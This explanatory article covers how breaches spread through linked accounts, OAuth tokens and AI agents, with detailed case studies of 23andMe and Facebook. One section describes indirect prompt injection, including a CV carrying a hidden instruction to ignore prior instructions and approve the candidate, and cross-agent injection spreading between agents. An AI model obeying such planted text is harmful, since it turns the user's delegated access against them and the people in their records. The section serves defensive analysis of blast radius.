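# How a small compromise spreads through linked accounts and AI agents: measuring, estimating and limiting it

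## What amplification is and how links create it

An attacker who breaks into one online account often gains access to more than that account. Services link accounts so that people can find relatives, share files, install apps and delegate tasks to software, and an attacker who controls an account can use the same links. Amplification is the resulting increase from a few compromised accounts to many affected people or accounts. Investigators can measure it after a breach, and defenders with a reasonably good list of the links can estimate it beforehand.

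On a hypothetical website, each member can see the profiles of 50 others. An attacker steals the passwords to 10 accounts, logs in to all of them and opens every profile they can see, which makes 500 views. Of those views, 100 are repeats of profiles the attacker has already seen from another stolen account. That leaves 400 other people whose profiles were seen, or 40 for each stolen account.

The 10 accounts are the *seeds*. A seed is whatever the attacker controls at the start, which can be an account, an AI agent or a token (a string that lets software into an account without the password). The profile-viewing feature is a *link*, meaning any feature or permission that lets whoever controls one account see data about another or control it. The 400 people suffered *exposure*, meaning the attacker can read data about them but cannot act in their names. If the attacker could also post, send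 messages or change settings as one of them, that would be *takeover*.

The *amplification factor* is the number of further people or accounts exposed or taken over, divided by the number of seeds. The figure needs a unit, in this case 40 people exposed per stolen account. Counting the same person more than once would inflate it to 50, and the error grows as the stolen accounts share more acquaintances.

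Those 400 people are also the *worst-case reach*, which is everything the attacker could reach from the seeds if every link worked. If the website instead locks the attacker out after 250 different profiles, the *realised reach*, which is what investigators find the attacker reached, is 250 people, and the factor falls to 25. Calculating the worst case requires only a map of the links, but measuring the realised reach requires logs, and gaps in them can make the figure too low. The difference between the two figures depends partly on the *time to containment*, which runs from the first unauthorised access until the attacker's access ends.

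### Four kinds of link

Some services show users' records to other users by design, as in the invented website's profile pages, lists of genetic relatives and staff directories. This kind of link only exposes records, because seeing a person's record does not let anyone log in as that person. The 2023 breach of the consumer genetics company 23andMe spread through such a feature.

An app can also ask one user for permissions that cover other people, such as access to her address book or her friends' profiles. If she agrees, the app can read information about a few hundred people who were never asked. For them the result is normally exposure again. The standard example is Facebook's old friends' permissions, which the Cambridge Analytica affair made notorious. An administrator's approval can go further. Anthropic's help pages describe a setting for business customers of its AI model, Claude,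 that lets an owner authorise a connection once for the whole team, whose members inherit it at first login. If a grant that broad includes sending or editing, whoever gains control of it can take over many accounts.

Vendors create a different sort of link, because a company whose product connects to its customers' accounts has to keep a token for each customer. A thief who gets into that store can use all the tokens. The thief can usually take over the customers' accounts, as far as each token permits, and the details of everyone recorded in them are exposed. If a token permits only reading, the result is exposure without takeover. The amplification factor can vary greatly with the unit counted. If one compromised vendor holds tokens for 200 customers, and each customer keeps records on 5,000 people, the factor can correctly be given as 200 accounts taken over per seed or as up to a million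 people exposed per seed. The 2025 theft of tokens from Drift, a chat product of the sales-software company Salesloft, was a compromise of this kind.

Last, a person can give an AI agent access to her mail, files or customer database. An attacker who gains control of the agent gains the same access, which exposes everyone in those records and lets the attacker take over her accounts within the limits she set for the agent.

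### How one service gets permission to act on another

Vendor products and agents mostly get their access through OAuth, the standard that lets a user authorize one service to act on another without sharing a password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with the earlier practice of sharing passwords. The outside service had to store the password, typically in readable form, and gained far more access than it needed. The user could cut off one service only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. A break-in at any of these services exposed the password and everything it protected.

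Hardt's own example is a woman who wants a printing service to print pictures that she keeps on a photo-sharing site. With OAuth it goes like this:

1. She asks the printing service to fetch her photos. It sends her browser to the photo site's authorisation server, the machine that issues tokens, with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. She logs in there, so the printing service never sees her password.
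3. A consent screen shows her what the printing service is asking for, and she approves.
4. The authorisation server sends her browser back to the printing service with a code.
5. The printing service presents that code, together with credentials of its own, and receives an *access token*, a string that lets software act on an account without its password.
6. It attaches the token to each request for a picture. The photo site's server checks the token and returns the picture.

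Every token has a *scope*, the list of actions and data that it permits. The scope is written as short strings that the photo site defines, each adding some access. One string might allow viewing photos and another deleting them. The token also expires, often quickly. The authorisation server can therefore issue a refresh token, a second string that the printing service exchanges for new access tokens so that the user doesn't have to log in again each time.

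This was an improvement because an attacker who breaks into the printing service no longer gets passwords, and the customer can revoke that one service's access without affecting the others. But the attacker may well get tokens. As Hardt notes, a web application keeps its users' tokens on its own server, where the users can't see them, so a printing service with 50,000 customers has 50,000 tokens in one place. According to *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), anyone who has an ordinary access token can use it without proving anything else.

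Refresh tokens are more valuable to a thief than access tokens. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, said in its January 2025 security guidance that a refresh token represents everything the user granted to that service, and that a thief who can use one can keep making access tokens. When the service runs on a secure server, a refresh token works only together with the service's own credentials. But those credentials are normally stored on the same server, so this requirement protects better against someone who intercepts a single token than against someone who has taken over the whole machine.

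### Why a token can outlast a password change

Changing the password after a break-in might achieve nothing in the photo example, because no step after step 2 uses it. The photo site's server checks the token, which stays valid until it expires or the authorisation server revokes it. Under the IETF's guidance, servers "may" revoke refresh tokens after a password change, so each provider decides whether to do so.

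Providers differ in which tokens they cancel after a password change. Microsoft's developer page *Refresh tokens* states that when a user changes her own password, refresh tokens that apps on her devices obtained with the old one stop working, but those held by an outside company's server stay valid. The server-held tokens last 90 days by default, and each use brings a fresh token, so a thief who keeps using them can keep access beyond that. An administrator's password reset in Microsoft's Azure portal also leaves these tokens valid, while one in its Entra admin centre revokes them. Google is stricter about apps that read a user's mail. Its *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* states that a new password cancels both access and refresh tokens for these apps, with exceptions that include anything built on Apps Script, Google's tool for small automations.

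In September 2026 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) warned about attackers who get into accounts without a password. They send the victim a link to a genuine consent screen and wait for the victim to approve their app. IC3 told victims that changing the password does not end this access, and that only invalidating the token in the account's security settings does. A new password does end such access to Google mail, but IC3's advice is the right assumption when nobody has checked the provider's rules. Time to containment should therefore be measured up to when the tokens are invalidated, which may be weeks after everyone has a new password.

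### Agents, connectors and prompt injection

An *AI agent* is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, using access someone has given it. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that names an operation, such as sending an email, and fills in the details. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes the loop in which agents run. The model reads its input and proposes a call, ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the input, and the model then proposes the next call. The sequence of calls depends on what the model reads as it runs, some of which comes from strangers, so nobody fixes it in advance.

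*Delegated access* is the set of permissions that an agent or app holds on behalf of a person or organisation. A *connector* is the software that links the agent to another service, and it usually stores the tokens for that service. According to Anthropic's help pages, Claude inherits the permissions of the person using a connector, so it cannot open a file that she cannot open. A custom connector with a shared credential, however, can reach whatever that credential can reach, no matter who is using it. Anyone estimating reach needs to know which arrangement is in place.

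According to Anthropic's documentation, the provider stores the tokens for remote connectors encrypted in a vault and deletes them when the user disconnects. The tokens carry the scopes the user approved. But if a connector does not state which scopes it needs, Claude requests the ones that the other service's authorisation server publishes, and these can be broader than the job requires. A company that runs agents for many customers also holds a great many tokens in one store, as the vendor does.

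*Prompt injection* is text in material an agent reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Researchers often call this form "indirect" to distinguish it from a user typing the malicious instruction. David C's 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does so. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) identifies three parties in such an attack: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The source's text steers the agent even though the source has no authority over it.

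This happens because the developer's instructions and the outsider's text reach the model in one stream of language, and according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), there is no reliable mechanism to keep the two apart. Older injection attacks on databases can be properly fixed by storing commands and data separately, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully curable, and advises designers to reduce its likelihood and limit the damage.

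The outsider can sometimes get the text to an agent just by sending an email. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes tasks that start automatically when a new message arrives in Gmail or a Slack channel. If a step needs approval, the task pauses until the user has reviewed it, but otherwise it runs without anyone having to click anything.

How much harm an injection can do depends on what the agent can access. Muruaga argues that an agent can leak documents only if it has a tool for sending messages outside, whatever text it reads. David C reaches the same conclusion from the defender's side, treating the possible impact as equal to giving the attacker the agent's tools directly. That overstates a typical attack, since the model may ignore the planted text or follow it badly, but it is the correct assumption for worst-case reach. Security people call this reach the "blast radius",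 and Muruaga defines it formally.

An attacker can also skip the agent and steal the connector's tokens, which may give more access than the agent does. According to OpenAI's page, app permission settings only control when ChatGPT asks before using access it already has. A rule that the agent must ask before sending mail would therefore stop an injected instruction from making it send mail without approval. The rule probably wouldn't stop a thief who uses the token elsewhere, because the token's scope still includes sending.

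### Spread that stops and spread that feeds itself

On the invented website, the attacker can read only 400 profiles. Each of those 400 people can see 50 others, but the attacker is not logged in as any of them and so can't use their access. Exposure therefore stops after one step unless the exposed data contains a password or token that lets the attacker take over an account.

Takeover can keep spreading because an attacker can use each new account in the same way as a seed. If viewing a profile gave control of it, the 400 accounts would give access to another 20,000 profiles, minus repeats, and those would give access to more. Takeover could also spread this way through AI agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes cross-agent injection, in which a compromised agent puts instructions into messages that other agents read. If one of those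 agents follows the instructions and can write messages, it can pass them on.

Whether such spread grows or dies out depends on the reproduction number, the average number of new takeovers that each takeover causes. If it is two, ten seeds lead to 20 takeovers, then 40, then 80, so the factor after three rounds is 14 accounts taken over per seed. After a fourth round it is 30. When takeovers cause more takeovers, a factor must also be reported with a date, because it rises with every round until someone stops the attack. On the website the factor cannot exceed 40, a limit that anyone with the list of who can see whom could have calculated beforehand.

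## Counting the multiplier: the 23andMe breach and genetic databases

23andMe, an American company that sold home DNA tests, had about 14.9 million customers in October 2023, when it found that someone had been copying customer data for months. The attacker got in by credential stuffing, which means trying email addresses and passwords stolen from other websites until some work. The breach is unusually useful for learning how to count amplification because the Canadian and British privacy regulators investigated it together and published figures for each kind of data.

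The count takes five steps: choose a unit, count the seeds, count the other people reached, remove duplicates, and split the result by type of data. The best-known figure for this breach is wrong because of an error in the seed count.

### What one account could show

A 23andMe customer's account held her ancestry reports, her raw genetic data and any health reports she had paid for. The *Penalty Notice* (2025) issued to 23andMe by Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes three features through which her account also showed data about other customers.

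The main one was DNA Relatives, an optional feature that matched customers who shared DNA. Each could see the other's display name, last login date and predicted relationship. Customers could also choose to share their ancestry reports, the matching stretches of DNA, a rough location, a birth year, a photograph, and their ancestors' names and birthplaces. One account could display 1,500 or 5,000 relatives, depending on the subscription. Family Tree, which was part of DNA Relatives, arranged the matches into a tree and showed less about each person. Connections let two unrelated customers agree to share information with each other, which could include health reports.

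All three links only expose data, but another feature could also have given the attacker control of profiles. It lets a customer transfer a DNA profile to a different account, for example when a child grows up and wants her own account. In July 2023 the attacker tried to transfer about 400 profiles and failed.

### The worldwide count

The natural unit for the multiplier is people exposed per account entered. Most reports of the breach put the number of accounts entered at 14,000. Which?'s *23andMe data breach affected 6.9 million customers*, for example, traces roughly 5.5 million DNA Relatives profiles and another 1.4 million Family Tree profiles to 14,000 accounts, a factor of about 490. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sues Chrome Holding Co*, which announces a lawsuit against the company under its new name, also gives a figure of about 14,000.

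The figure of 14,000 accounts is probably a result of rounding. 23andMe told the US securities regulator that the attacker had reached 0.1% of its customers' accounts, and TechRadar's *23andMe hackers accessed a whole lot of user's personal data* shows how that percentage was then multiplied by the "more than 14 million" customers in the company's earnings report. But 0.1% could be rounded from anything between 0.05% and 0.15%, or 7,000 to 21,000 accounts. The company later gave regulators an exact count of 18,222, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe* (2025). That is 0.12% of 14.9 million customers, which is consistent with the company's original statement.

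A third number, 14,601, is the approximate number of successful logins by the attacker between 1 May and 18 September 2023, according to the penalty notice. Some summaries report it as a number of accounts. The attacker could log in to one account many times, so there should be at least as many logins as accounts, but 14,601 is lower than the figure of 18,222 accounts. The attack ran a few days longer at each end, which may explain some of the gap, but neither regulator addresses it. The regulators also mix the two units, since the ICO counts 9,974 successful logins in May and the joint report gives the same figure as accounts. The figure of 18,222 is the best available because the company broke it down by country and by type of data.

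Counting the people reached is easier. The joint report says the attacker reached the DNA Relatives profiles of 5,497,376 people and the Family Tree profiles of another 1,468,791. Nobody is in both groups, so the total is 6,966,167 people, or 382 per account entered. If 14,000 is used as the number of accounts entered, the factor is 498, slightly above the usual 490 because the popular totals are rounded down.

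Double counting could have inflated this factor in two ways. The same table lists 5,512,131 ancestry reports, and nearly all of them belong to people already counted under DNA Relatives. Adding them would bring the total to 12.5 million and the factor to 685. The lists of relatives also overlap heavily. If every entered account had shown just 1,500 relatives, the attacker would have seen 27 million entries, nearly twice the number of customers the company had. (The section on computing the worst case uses these limits to test a forecast.) Some people whose own accounts the attacker entered also appeared in another victim's list. Even if all 18,222 did, removing them would lower the factor only to 381.

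An investigator can also miss people by overlooking one of the ways accounts are linked. 23andMe at first assumed that an account without a DNA sample held no genetic data. In January 2024 it learned that some people open such accounts only to receive someone else's reports through Connections, and a new search found 46 more victims. They barely change the total here, but the same mistake would be serious on a service where most sharing worked that way.

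23andMe's early totals were far too low. The company reported 1.1 million people affected in mid-October 2023, 5.6 million by the end of the month, and almost 7 million in December. Dividing each total by the eventual 18,222 seed accounts gives factors of about 61, 308 and 383. When calculating a factor in the first weeks after a breach, it is safer to treat the count of people as a minimum.

### Why the British ratio does not measure British accounts

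The attacker entered 611 accounts belonging to people in the UK, and reached the DNA Relatives profiles of 120,031 UK customers and the Family Tree profiles of 35,561 others. That makes 155,592 people, or about 255 per account. The same calculation for Canada, with 769 accounts and 318,865 people, gives about 415 per account.

The national figures can't be used to tell whether a Canadian account exposed more people than a British one, because relatives live in different countries. An entered account in Ohio might have listed a cousin in Leeds, who is then counted in the British total of 155,592 although no British account exposed her. The 611 British accounts also exposed people in other countries, whom the British total leaves out. In a country where the attacker entered no accounts, thousands of people might still have lost data, and calculating the ratio would require dividing by zero.

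To count the people exposed through the 611 British accounts, an investigator would need to merge the lists of relatives that those accounts displayed. Neither regulator published such lists. The national total is still useful for deciding whom to notify and how large a fine should be, but only the worldwide figure is suitable for estimating how many people are exposed through one compromised account, because it includes every account the attacker entered and everyone reached through them.

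The British headline figure of 155,592 people also leaves out the seeds. 23andMe reported 156,204 people to the ICO, which adds the 611 seed account holders and one person reached through Connections. An amplification factor correctly excludes the seeds because it counts only further people, but a total of victims should include those 611 account holders, who lost the most.

### Splitting the count by type of data

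The regulators' figures for each type of data look like this:

| Data reached | Whose data | Worldwide | UK |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| DNA Relatives profiles | Other customers | 5,497,376 | 120,031 |
| Family Tree profiles only | Other customers | 1,468,791 | 35,561 |
| Health reports | Account holders | 8,217 | 320 |
| Self-reported health conditions | Account holders | 63 | 3 |
| Raw genetic data, viewed | Account holders | 49 | 2 |

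In the UK, the attacker reached 196 DNA Relatives profiles for every account entered, one health report for roughly every two accounts, and one set of raw genetic data for every 306 accounts. The health reports and raw data came from the entered accounts, so their amplification factor is close to zero. The headline figure of 255 applies to names, family relationships and whatever else people had chosen to show their relatives.

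Such data can still do harm. The seller advertised files labelled by ancestry, including Ashkenazi Jewish and Chinese, and one British customer told the ICO that she was "extremely anxious" about her family's safety. The ICO treated the profiles as sensitive data in their own right because they can reveal ethnic origin. But a single factor that combines the relatives list and the raw data would not help someone decide which to protect first.

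The least certain figure is the one for downloads of raw data, the most sensitive data in the breach. 23andMe's logs recorded the wrong internet address for each download, so investigators couldn't search for the attacker's address. The company instead searched for downloads within six hours of a suspicious login and found 18. The regulators thought this too narrow. They proposed counting every download from an account the attacker had entered, from the break-in until 9 October 2023. That came to more than 270 accounts, although customers presumably made some of those downloads themselves. After a second analysis using locations and internet providers, the company reduced its figure to four, which the regulators did not verify.

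The factor can also rise when harm falls, which can mislead people who use it to judge a defence. Suppose 23andMe had kept the attacker out of half the accounts. Because the lists of relatives overlap, the number of people exposed would have fallen by less than half, say to 5 million. The factor would have risen from 382 to 549, although 2 million fewer people had lost data. Correcting the seed count from 14,000 to 18,222 lowers the factor by almost a quarter, although the number of people exposed stays the same. It is safer to always give the number of seed accounts and the number of people exposed beside the factor.

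### Reused passwords or missing safeguards

23andMe placed the cause outside the company. In the December 2023 update to *Addressing Data Security Concerns* (2023), it said it had no indication of a security incident in its own systems. It was blunter in a letter to victims' lawyers, quoted in Malwarebytes' *23andMe blames “negligent” breach victims, says it’s their own fault* (2024), where it said users had "negligently recycled" their passwords.

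This has some merit. The attacker used passwords that customers had also used elsewhere, and since 2019 the company had offered them a second login step, such as a code from an app. The regulators replied that this step should have been compulsory. About 78% of customers relied on a password alone, while only 0.2% used the app and 21.5% logged in through Google or Apple. The company reported that the attacker entered no accounts in the last two groups. If those accounts had been breached at the same rate as password-only accounts, the attacker would have entered about 5,000 of them. The reported zero is slightly less certain than it looks, because 23andMe's first search left out accounts that used the app or Google, assuming they were safe.

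23andMe said it had kept the second login step optional because its customers tended to be older and less used to technology. The regulators pointed out that it could have emailed customers a code, which is easier than using an app. The company made emailed codes the minimum in November 2023. It had also checked new passwords against only 20,000 common ones, although free lists of hundreds of millions of leaked passwords were available. Its chief security officer told the regulators that the company had not considered credential stuffing a high risk.

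The amplification factor is a stronger argument against blaming users. Even if all 18,222 account holders were careless, they make up about 0.3% of the people affected. Someone with a unique password and a second login step still had her profile stolen if a third cousin had reused his password. The ICO similarly argued that so much sharing between customers called for particularly strong security. 23andMe answered that people who share data with thousands of strangers can hardly be anxious about its disclosure. The ICO replied, more convincingly, that agreeing to show a profile to other customers is not agreeing to have it posted on a criminal forum.

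Yet their remedies dealt almost entirely with logins, monitoring and raw data. None of the seven improvements in the joint report's summary concerns how many relatives one account can display. These measures can reduce the number of seed accounts and stop an attack sooner, but an attacker who gets into an account may still see as many relatives as before.

### The warnings of July and August 2023

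On 6 July 2023 the attacker logged in to a single account over a million times and crashed the site. At the end of the month, the attacker tried to transfer about 400 profiles. Only someone logged in to an account can start a transfer, so the regulators thought the company should have realised that an outsider had access to hundreds of accounts. The company blocked transfers and reset the affected customers' passwords, but its investigation found only limited access to 19 American accounts and did not uncover the wider attack.

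On 10 and 11 August someone wrote to 23andMe claiming to have data on 10 million customers. The incident team gave the case its lowest priority, the level used for a lost laptop. The team noted that an image posted online matched genuine DNA Relatives pages, but decided it could have come from someone using the feature normally. On 18 August they closed the case as a hoax. The claim was exaggerated, but the company later connected it to the breach.

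Another sign of the attack was a fall in the share of login attempts that succeeded, from about 80% normally to about 70% at the height of the attack, according to the ICO. The company had no alert for this. It started a full investigation only after an employee saw the data for sale on Reddit on 1 October.

The delay gave the attacker time for a second wave in September, which compromised 4,364 more accounts, nearly a quarter of the total. Multiplying these by 382 would overstate the number of people newly exposed, at 1.7 million, because later accounts list many relatives whom earlier ones had already exposed. The ICO's chronology allows a better estimate. It shows that the attacker began copying Family Tree profiles only in late August, so if the company had cut off access when it closed the hoax case, most of the 1.47 million people who lost only Family Tree data would probably have escaped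 exposure. The company didn't end all logged-in sessions until 9 October, 163 days after the first break-in.

### Findings, fines and settlements

The Canadian commissioner found that 23andMe had broken the country's privacy law by failing to protect the data. The commissioner also found that the company had left raw genetic data out of its early reports and had waited until January 2024 to tell people that someone had entered their accounts, more than a month after identifying those accounts. The commissioner accepted the later security improvements and recorded the complaint as "well-founded and resolved", but did not fine the company because the law does not allow it (CP24, 2025). The ICO fined the company £2.31 million, about half of what it had first proposed, after considering the company's worsening finances.

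23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, sold its assets and became Chrome Holding Co. The settlement of the American class actions covers roughly 6.4 million people (Quartz, 2026). The court gave final approval on 30 January 2026, according to the law firm Keller Rohrback's case page, *23andMe Data Breach*. The judge approved a payout of $46.75 million in July, according to KTVU's *23andMe data breach victims to receive $46.75 million payout* (2026). That is about $7 per person before costs. Insurance paid for about $13 million of the first $14.3 million (Insurance Journal, 2026). A separate Canadian settlement provides $3.25 million for more than 300,000 customers (Bloomberg Law, *23andMe Judge Approves Canadian Data Breach Deal, Legal Fees*, 2026). Because these cases settled, they produced no ruling on whether the company or its customers were to blame.

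### People who never took a test

These counts include only 23andMe's customers. Relatives who never sent in a sample share DNA with those customers, and a stolen profile may name their common ancestors. In October 2023 the seller of the stolen data advertised that one family's test reveals a great deal about distant cousins. Research on genealogy databases supports part of this claim, although the advertisement itself is poor evidence.

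In *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches* (2018), Yaniv Erlich and colleagues measured how often a search with one person's DNA would find a relative among 1.28 million people in the database of MyHeritage, another consumer DNA company. For people of European descent, about 60% of searches found a third cousin or closer relative, and about 15% found a second cousin or closer. A genealogist can then use public family records to trace the unknown person through that cousin. Erlich's team also calculated that a database covering only 2% of a population would contain a third cousin or closer relative of almost everyone in that population.

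That is about 50 people within reach of a search for each person in the database. This ratio is not comparable to 23andMe's 382 because the unit is different. The searcher must already have the unknown person's DNA, for example from a crime scene, and must then do the genealogical work, which can fail. The 60% also applies to a group that the database represented unusually well.

Two later studies dealt with the DNA itself. Some genealogy sites let users upload a DNA file from another company and then report which stretches match other people's. In *Attacks on genetic privacy via uploads to genealogical databases*, Michael Edge and Graham Coop (2020) used publicly available genomes to estimate how much these reports reveal. Everyone has two copies of most stretches of DNA, and they estimated that an attacker with about 900 uploads could learn at least one copy across as much as 82% of the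 genome of a typical person of European ancestry.

Peter Ney, Luis Ceze and Tadayoshi Kohno (2020), in *Genotype Extraction and False Relative Attacks*, tried a related method on GEDmatch, a genealogy site that accepts uploads. They targeted only test profiles that they had uploaded themselves, and recovered 92% of the genetic markers with 98% accuracy. At 23andMe, the attacker got raw genetic data only from accounts whose passwords worked. On a site with a sufficiently detailed comparison tool, an attacker with an ordinary account could have obtained much of other users' raw data, so the amplification factor for raw data would no longer be near zero.

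Edge and Coop suggested that sites report only long matching stretches of DNA and accept only files that carry a testing company's digital signature. In May 2019, GEDmatch began hiding profiles from police searches unless their owners opted in. This does not limit what other users can learn by comparing DNA files.

23andMe temporarily switched off some DNA Relatives features in October 2023 as a precaution. It now requires either a second login step or a Google or Apple login, and checks passwords against nearly a billion leaked ones. Anyone who asks to download raw genetic data must give the account holder's date of birth, and 23andMe waits 48 hours before sending the email that says the file is ready, which gives customers some time to notice a request they didn't make. The date of birth is weaker protection, since it often appears in public posts and earlier breaches, and the attacker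 could see it in the accounts they broke into.

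## Social networks: friends' permissions and stolen tokens

Two Facebook breaches spread through friendships but gave different kinds of access. In the Cambridge Analytica affair, about 270,000 people installed a quiz app that collected data on up to 87 million people, nearly all of them friends of the installers. The app could only read friends' data, much as the 23andMe attacker could only read relatives' profiles. In September 2018, attackers moved from friend to friend and stole access tokens for about 30 million accounts, and each token gave them control of the account.

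### What the friends' permissions allowed

Facebook let outside developers build apps that asked users for permissions on a consent screen. From April 2010, these permissions could cover data about the user's friends, as Symeonidis, Biczók and colleagues explain in *Collateral damage of Facebook third-party applications*, a 2018 study. One permission covered friends' birthdays, for example, and another covered their locations. Facebook didn't notify the friends or ask for their consent. Friends could opt out in a settings menu, but the default settings shared most kinds of data.

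Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, used these permissions in a personality quiz app called "thisisyourdigitallife". In a complaint against the data company Cambridge Analytica, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2019) alleged that the app collected profiles from 250,000 to 270,000 users and 50 to 65 million of their friends. It also alleged that Kogan and the company got the users' consent by deception. The data were used to train an algorithm that scored the personalities of users and their friends, and the company matched the scores with US voter records to target advertising.

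In April 2014 Facebook announced that apps would lose access to friends' data, but it gave existing apps another year. According to the FTC, Kogan could use the extra year because he had adapted an existing app. Facebook said that after that year, an app could get a friend's data only if the friend had also accepted the app. The change may have been incomplete, because Symeonidis and colleagues could still retrieve up to 14 kinds of data about friends through versions of the developer interface that ran until July 2017. They reported this to Facebook and had received no reply by April 2018.

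### How Facebook arrived at 87 million

The figure of "up to 87 million people" comes from Facebook's chief technology officer, Schroepfer (2018), in *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook*. Mark Zuckerberg explained the method to reporters the same day, in a call transcribed in Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018). The company had no logs of exactly when the app had requested each user's list of friends, so it assumed that the app had copied each list when it was as long as it could have been during the period. Zuckerberg was confident that the true number was not higher and said it "very well could be less".

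In a note quoted in TechRadar's *Cambridge Analytica may actually have data on 87 million users, says Facebook*, Facebook says the total counts each account only once and includes the people who installed the app. Subtracting those 270,000 installers from 87 million and dividing the result by 270,000 gives at most 321 other people exposed per installer.

Other official figures give lower factors. Zuckerberg's prepared testimony to Congress, published by PBS, gives about 300,000 installers, which lowers the factor to 289. That count may be a better match for the 87 million, which includes people outside the US, because the FTC describes its 250,000 to 270,000 installers as US users. The FTC's ranges give a factor between 185 and 260.

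The length of friend lists offers a rough check on these estimates. *The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2011) analysed all 721 million active Facebook users and found an average of 190 friends. Users in the United States had about 214 friends within the country. An installer can't expose more friends than she has, so a factor of 321 would require unusually long lists with no overlap between them. The true factor was probably closer to the FTC's range, which fits ordinary friend lists better. A factor of 321 is still possible, because lists may have grown after 2011 and people who install apps may have more friends than most.

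### One person's consent, another person's exposure

Researchers use the term *interdependent privacy* for when one person's privacy depends on other people's decisions. The quiz is an unusually clear case, because each person who installed it decided for a few hundred friends who had no say. By contrast, customers who joined 23andMe's DNA Relatives chose to show their profiles to strangers, although they had no control over those strangers' passwords.

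Symeonidis and colleagues argue that a user who shows friends her birthday has not given informed consent for their apps to collect it, because she doesn't know which apps they install or what those apps collect. Many people also never change the default settings, and a Facebook friend may be a distant acquaintance whose judgement she has no reason to trust. The installer's right to decide can be defended on the grounds that the user has accepted that her friends know her birthday and might tell others, but the point about information is convincing, for much the same reason as the ICO's reply to 23andMe about consent.

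*If You Can't Beat them, Join them*, a 2017 paper on apps that connect to cloud storage, summarises economic models in which rational users who care about their friends still adopt invasive apps. In these models, an app's ranking was a poor guide to the harm it could do to users' friends. The paper adds that every app connected to cloud storage can cause this kind of harm, whereas only some Facebook apps could.

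Symeonidis and colleagues measured how many Facebook apps requested data about users' friends. They used an existing dataset of 16,808 apps from 2012 to 2014, which listed each app's permissions and number of monthly users. Of these apps, 1,202 (about 7%) requested data about friends. Of the 207 that did so and had at least 10,000 monthly users, 72% requested one kind of data about friends, several requested 11 kinds, and 97 requested friends' photos.

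They also calculated how likely it was that at least one of a person's friends had a given app. TripAdvisor, the most popular app that collected friends' data, had about 10 million monthly users when Facebook had 1.1 billion, so any one friend had a 0.9% chance of using it. For someone with 200 friends, the chance that none of them used it is 0.991 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 16%. That leaves an 84% chance of exposure, consistent with the study's "greater than 80%". (A related formula, for the share of a whole network that an attacker can observe, belongs to the section on computing the worst case.)

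The result depends heavily on the app's popularity. *Collateral Damage of Facebook Apps*, an earlier conference paper by Symeonidis, Shirazi and colleagues (2016), concludes that an app with more than 500,000 users reaches the average user with 80% likelihood. The paper's formula gives about 9% for an app of that size, so the 80% holds only for the very largest apps. Neither paper had data on individual privacy settings, and the 2018 calculations of how much data apps could collect assume that Facebook granted every request.

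The team's survey of 114 people found that 81% were very or extremely concerned about friends' apps collecting their data without approval, and 69% always wanted to know when their own apps collected data about friends. When asked about a friend's app, 99 people said they would restrict its access to their data, but at most 35% had already used the setting that does this. The researchers recruited mostly young, well-educated people from their own circles and don't generalize the percentages to all Facebook users.

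### The case for letting apps see friends

Zuckerberg testified that Facebook had wanted social apps such as a calendar that shows friends' birthdays, a map that shows where they live and an address book with their pictures. None of these works well if every friend has to join the app first. Facebook's search by phone number was useful for a similar reason. According to Schroepfer, it made up 7% of all searches in Bangladesh, and it helped most where many people share a name or where typing a full name takes effort.

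Attackers used the same search to look up phone numbers and email addresses they already had, then copied the matching public profiles. Facebook limited how many searches could come from one IP address, but the attackers rotated through hundreds of thousands of them. Schroepfer thought most people on Facebook could have had their public profile copied this way, and the company switched the feature off in April 2018.

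Zuckerberg told reporters that Facebook had seen its job as providing tools and had left people responsible for how they used them. In the quiz case, he said, "people chose to share that data" with Kogan. He also said that, in retrospect, this view was too limited. It never fit the quiz takers' friends, who had not chosen to share their data.

The benefits justify some sharing, but a birthday calendar needs only birthdays, not photos or work histories. Some of Facebook's changes in April 2018 kept a feature while removing most of the exposure. For example, apps for managing groups could still read posts but could no longer see who had written them unless that member agreed.

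### The stolen tokens of September 2018

Facebook's "View As" feature let a user see her own page as a particular friend would see it. In July 2017 the company introduced a new video uploader, which could appear on that page through a tool for posting birthday greetings. When it did, it created a token with full access to the friend's account, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)*. Someone who obtained the token could repeat the process from the friend's account to get a token for one of the friend's friends, and so on. Victims did not have to click anything, unlike those of the 2017 Google Docs worm, who each had to approve an app.

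The attackers could take over accounts as well as see their data, because Facebook accepts such a token in place of a password. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) said the attackers had gained the ability to log on as the account holder. Facebook's *An Update on the Security Issue* (Rosen, 2018) lists only data that the attackers read and does not mention them posting or changing settings. They seem to have used their control mainly to steal more tokens.

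They began with a set of accounts they already controlled, whose number Facebook didn't publish. A script moved from friend to friend until it had tokens for about 400,000 people. The attackers then used part of those people's friend lists to steal tokens for about 30 million. Rosen divides the victims by what the attackers obtained:

| People | Data the attackers obtained |
|---|---|
| 400,000 | Timeline posts, friend lists, groups and the names of recent Messenger conversations |
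| 15 million | Name and contact details |
| 14 million | Name and contact details, plus profile details such as religion, birth date, workplace, the last 10 places visited and the 15 latest searches |
| 1 million | None |

The three larger groups add up to 30 million, and Rosen doesn't say whether that total includes the 400,000. The attackers couldn't read private messages, except those sent to a business or other public page that one of the 400,000 managed. The Irish regulator's total is 29 million accounts, about 3 million of them in the European Economic Area. This is probably the 30 million minus the 1 million who lost no data.

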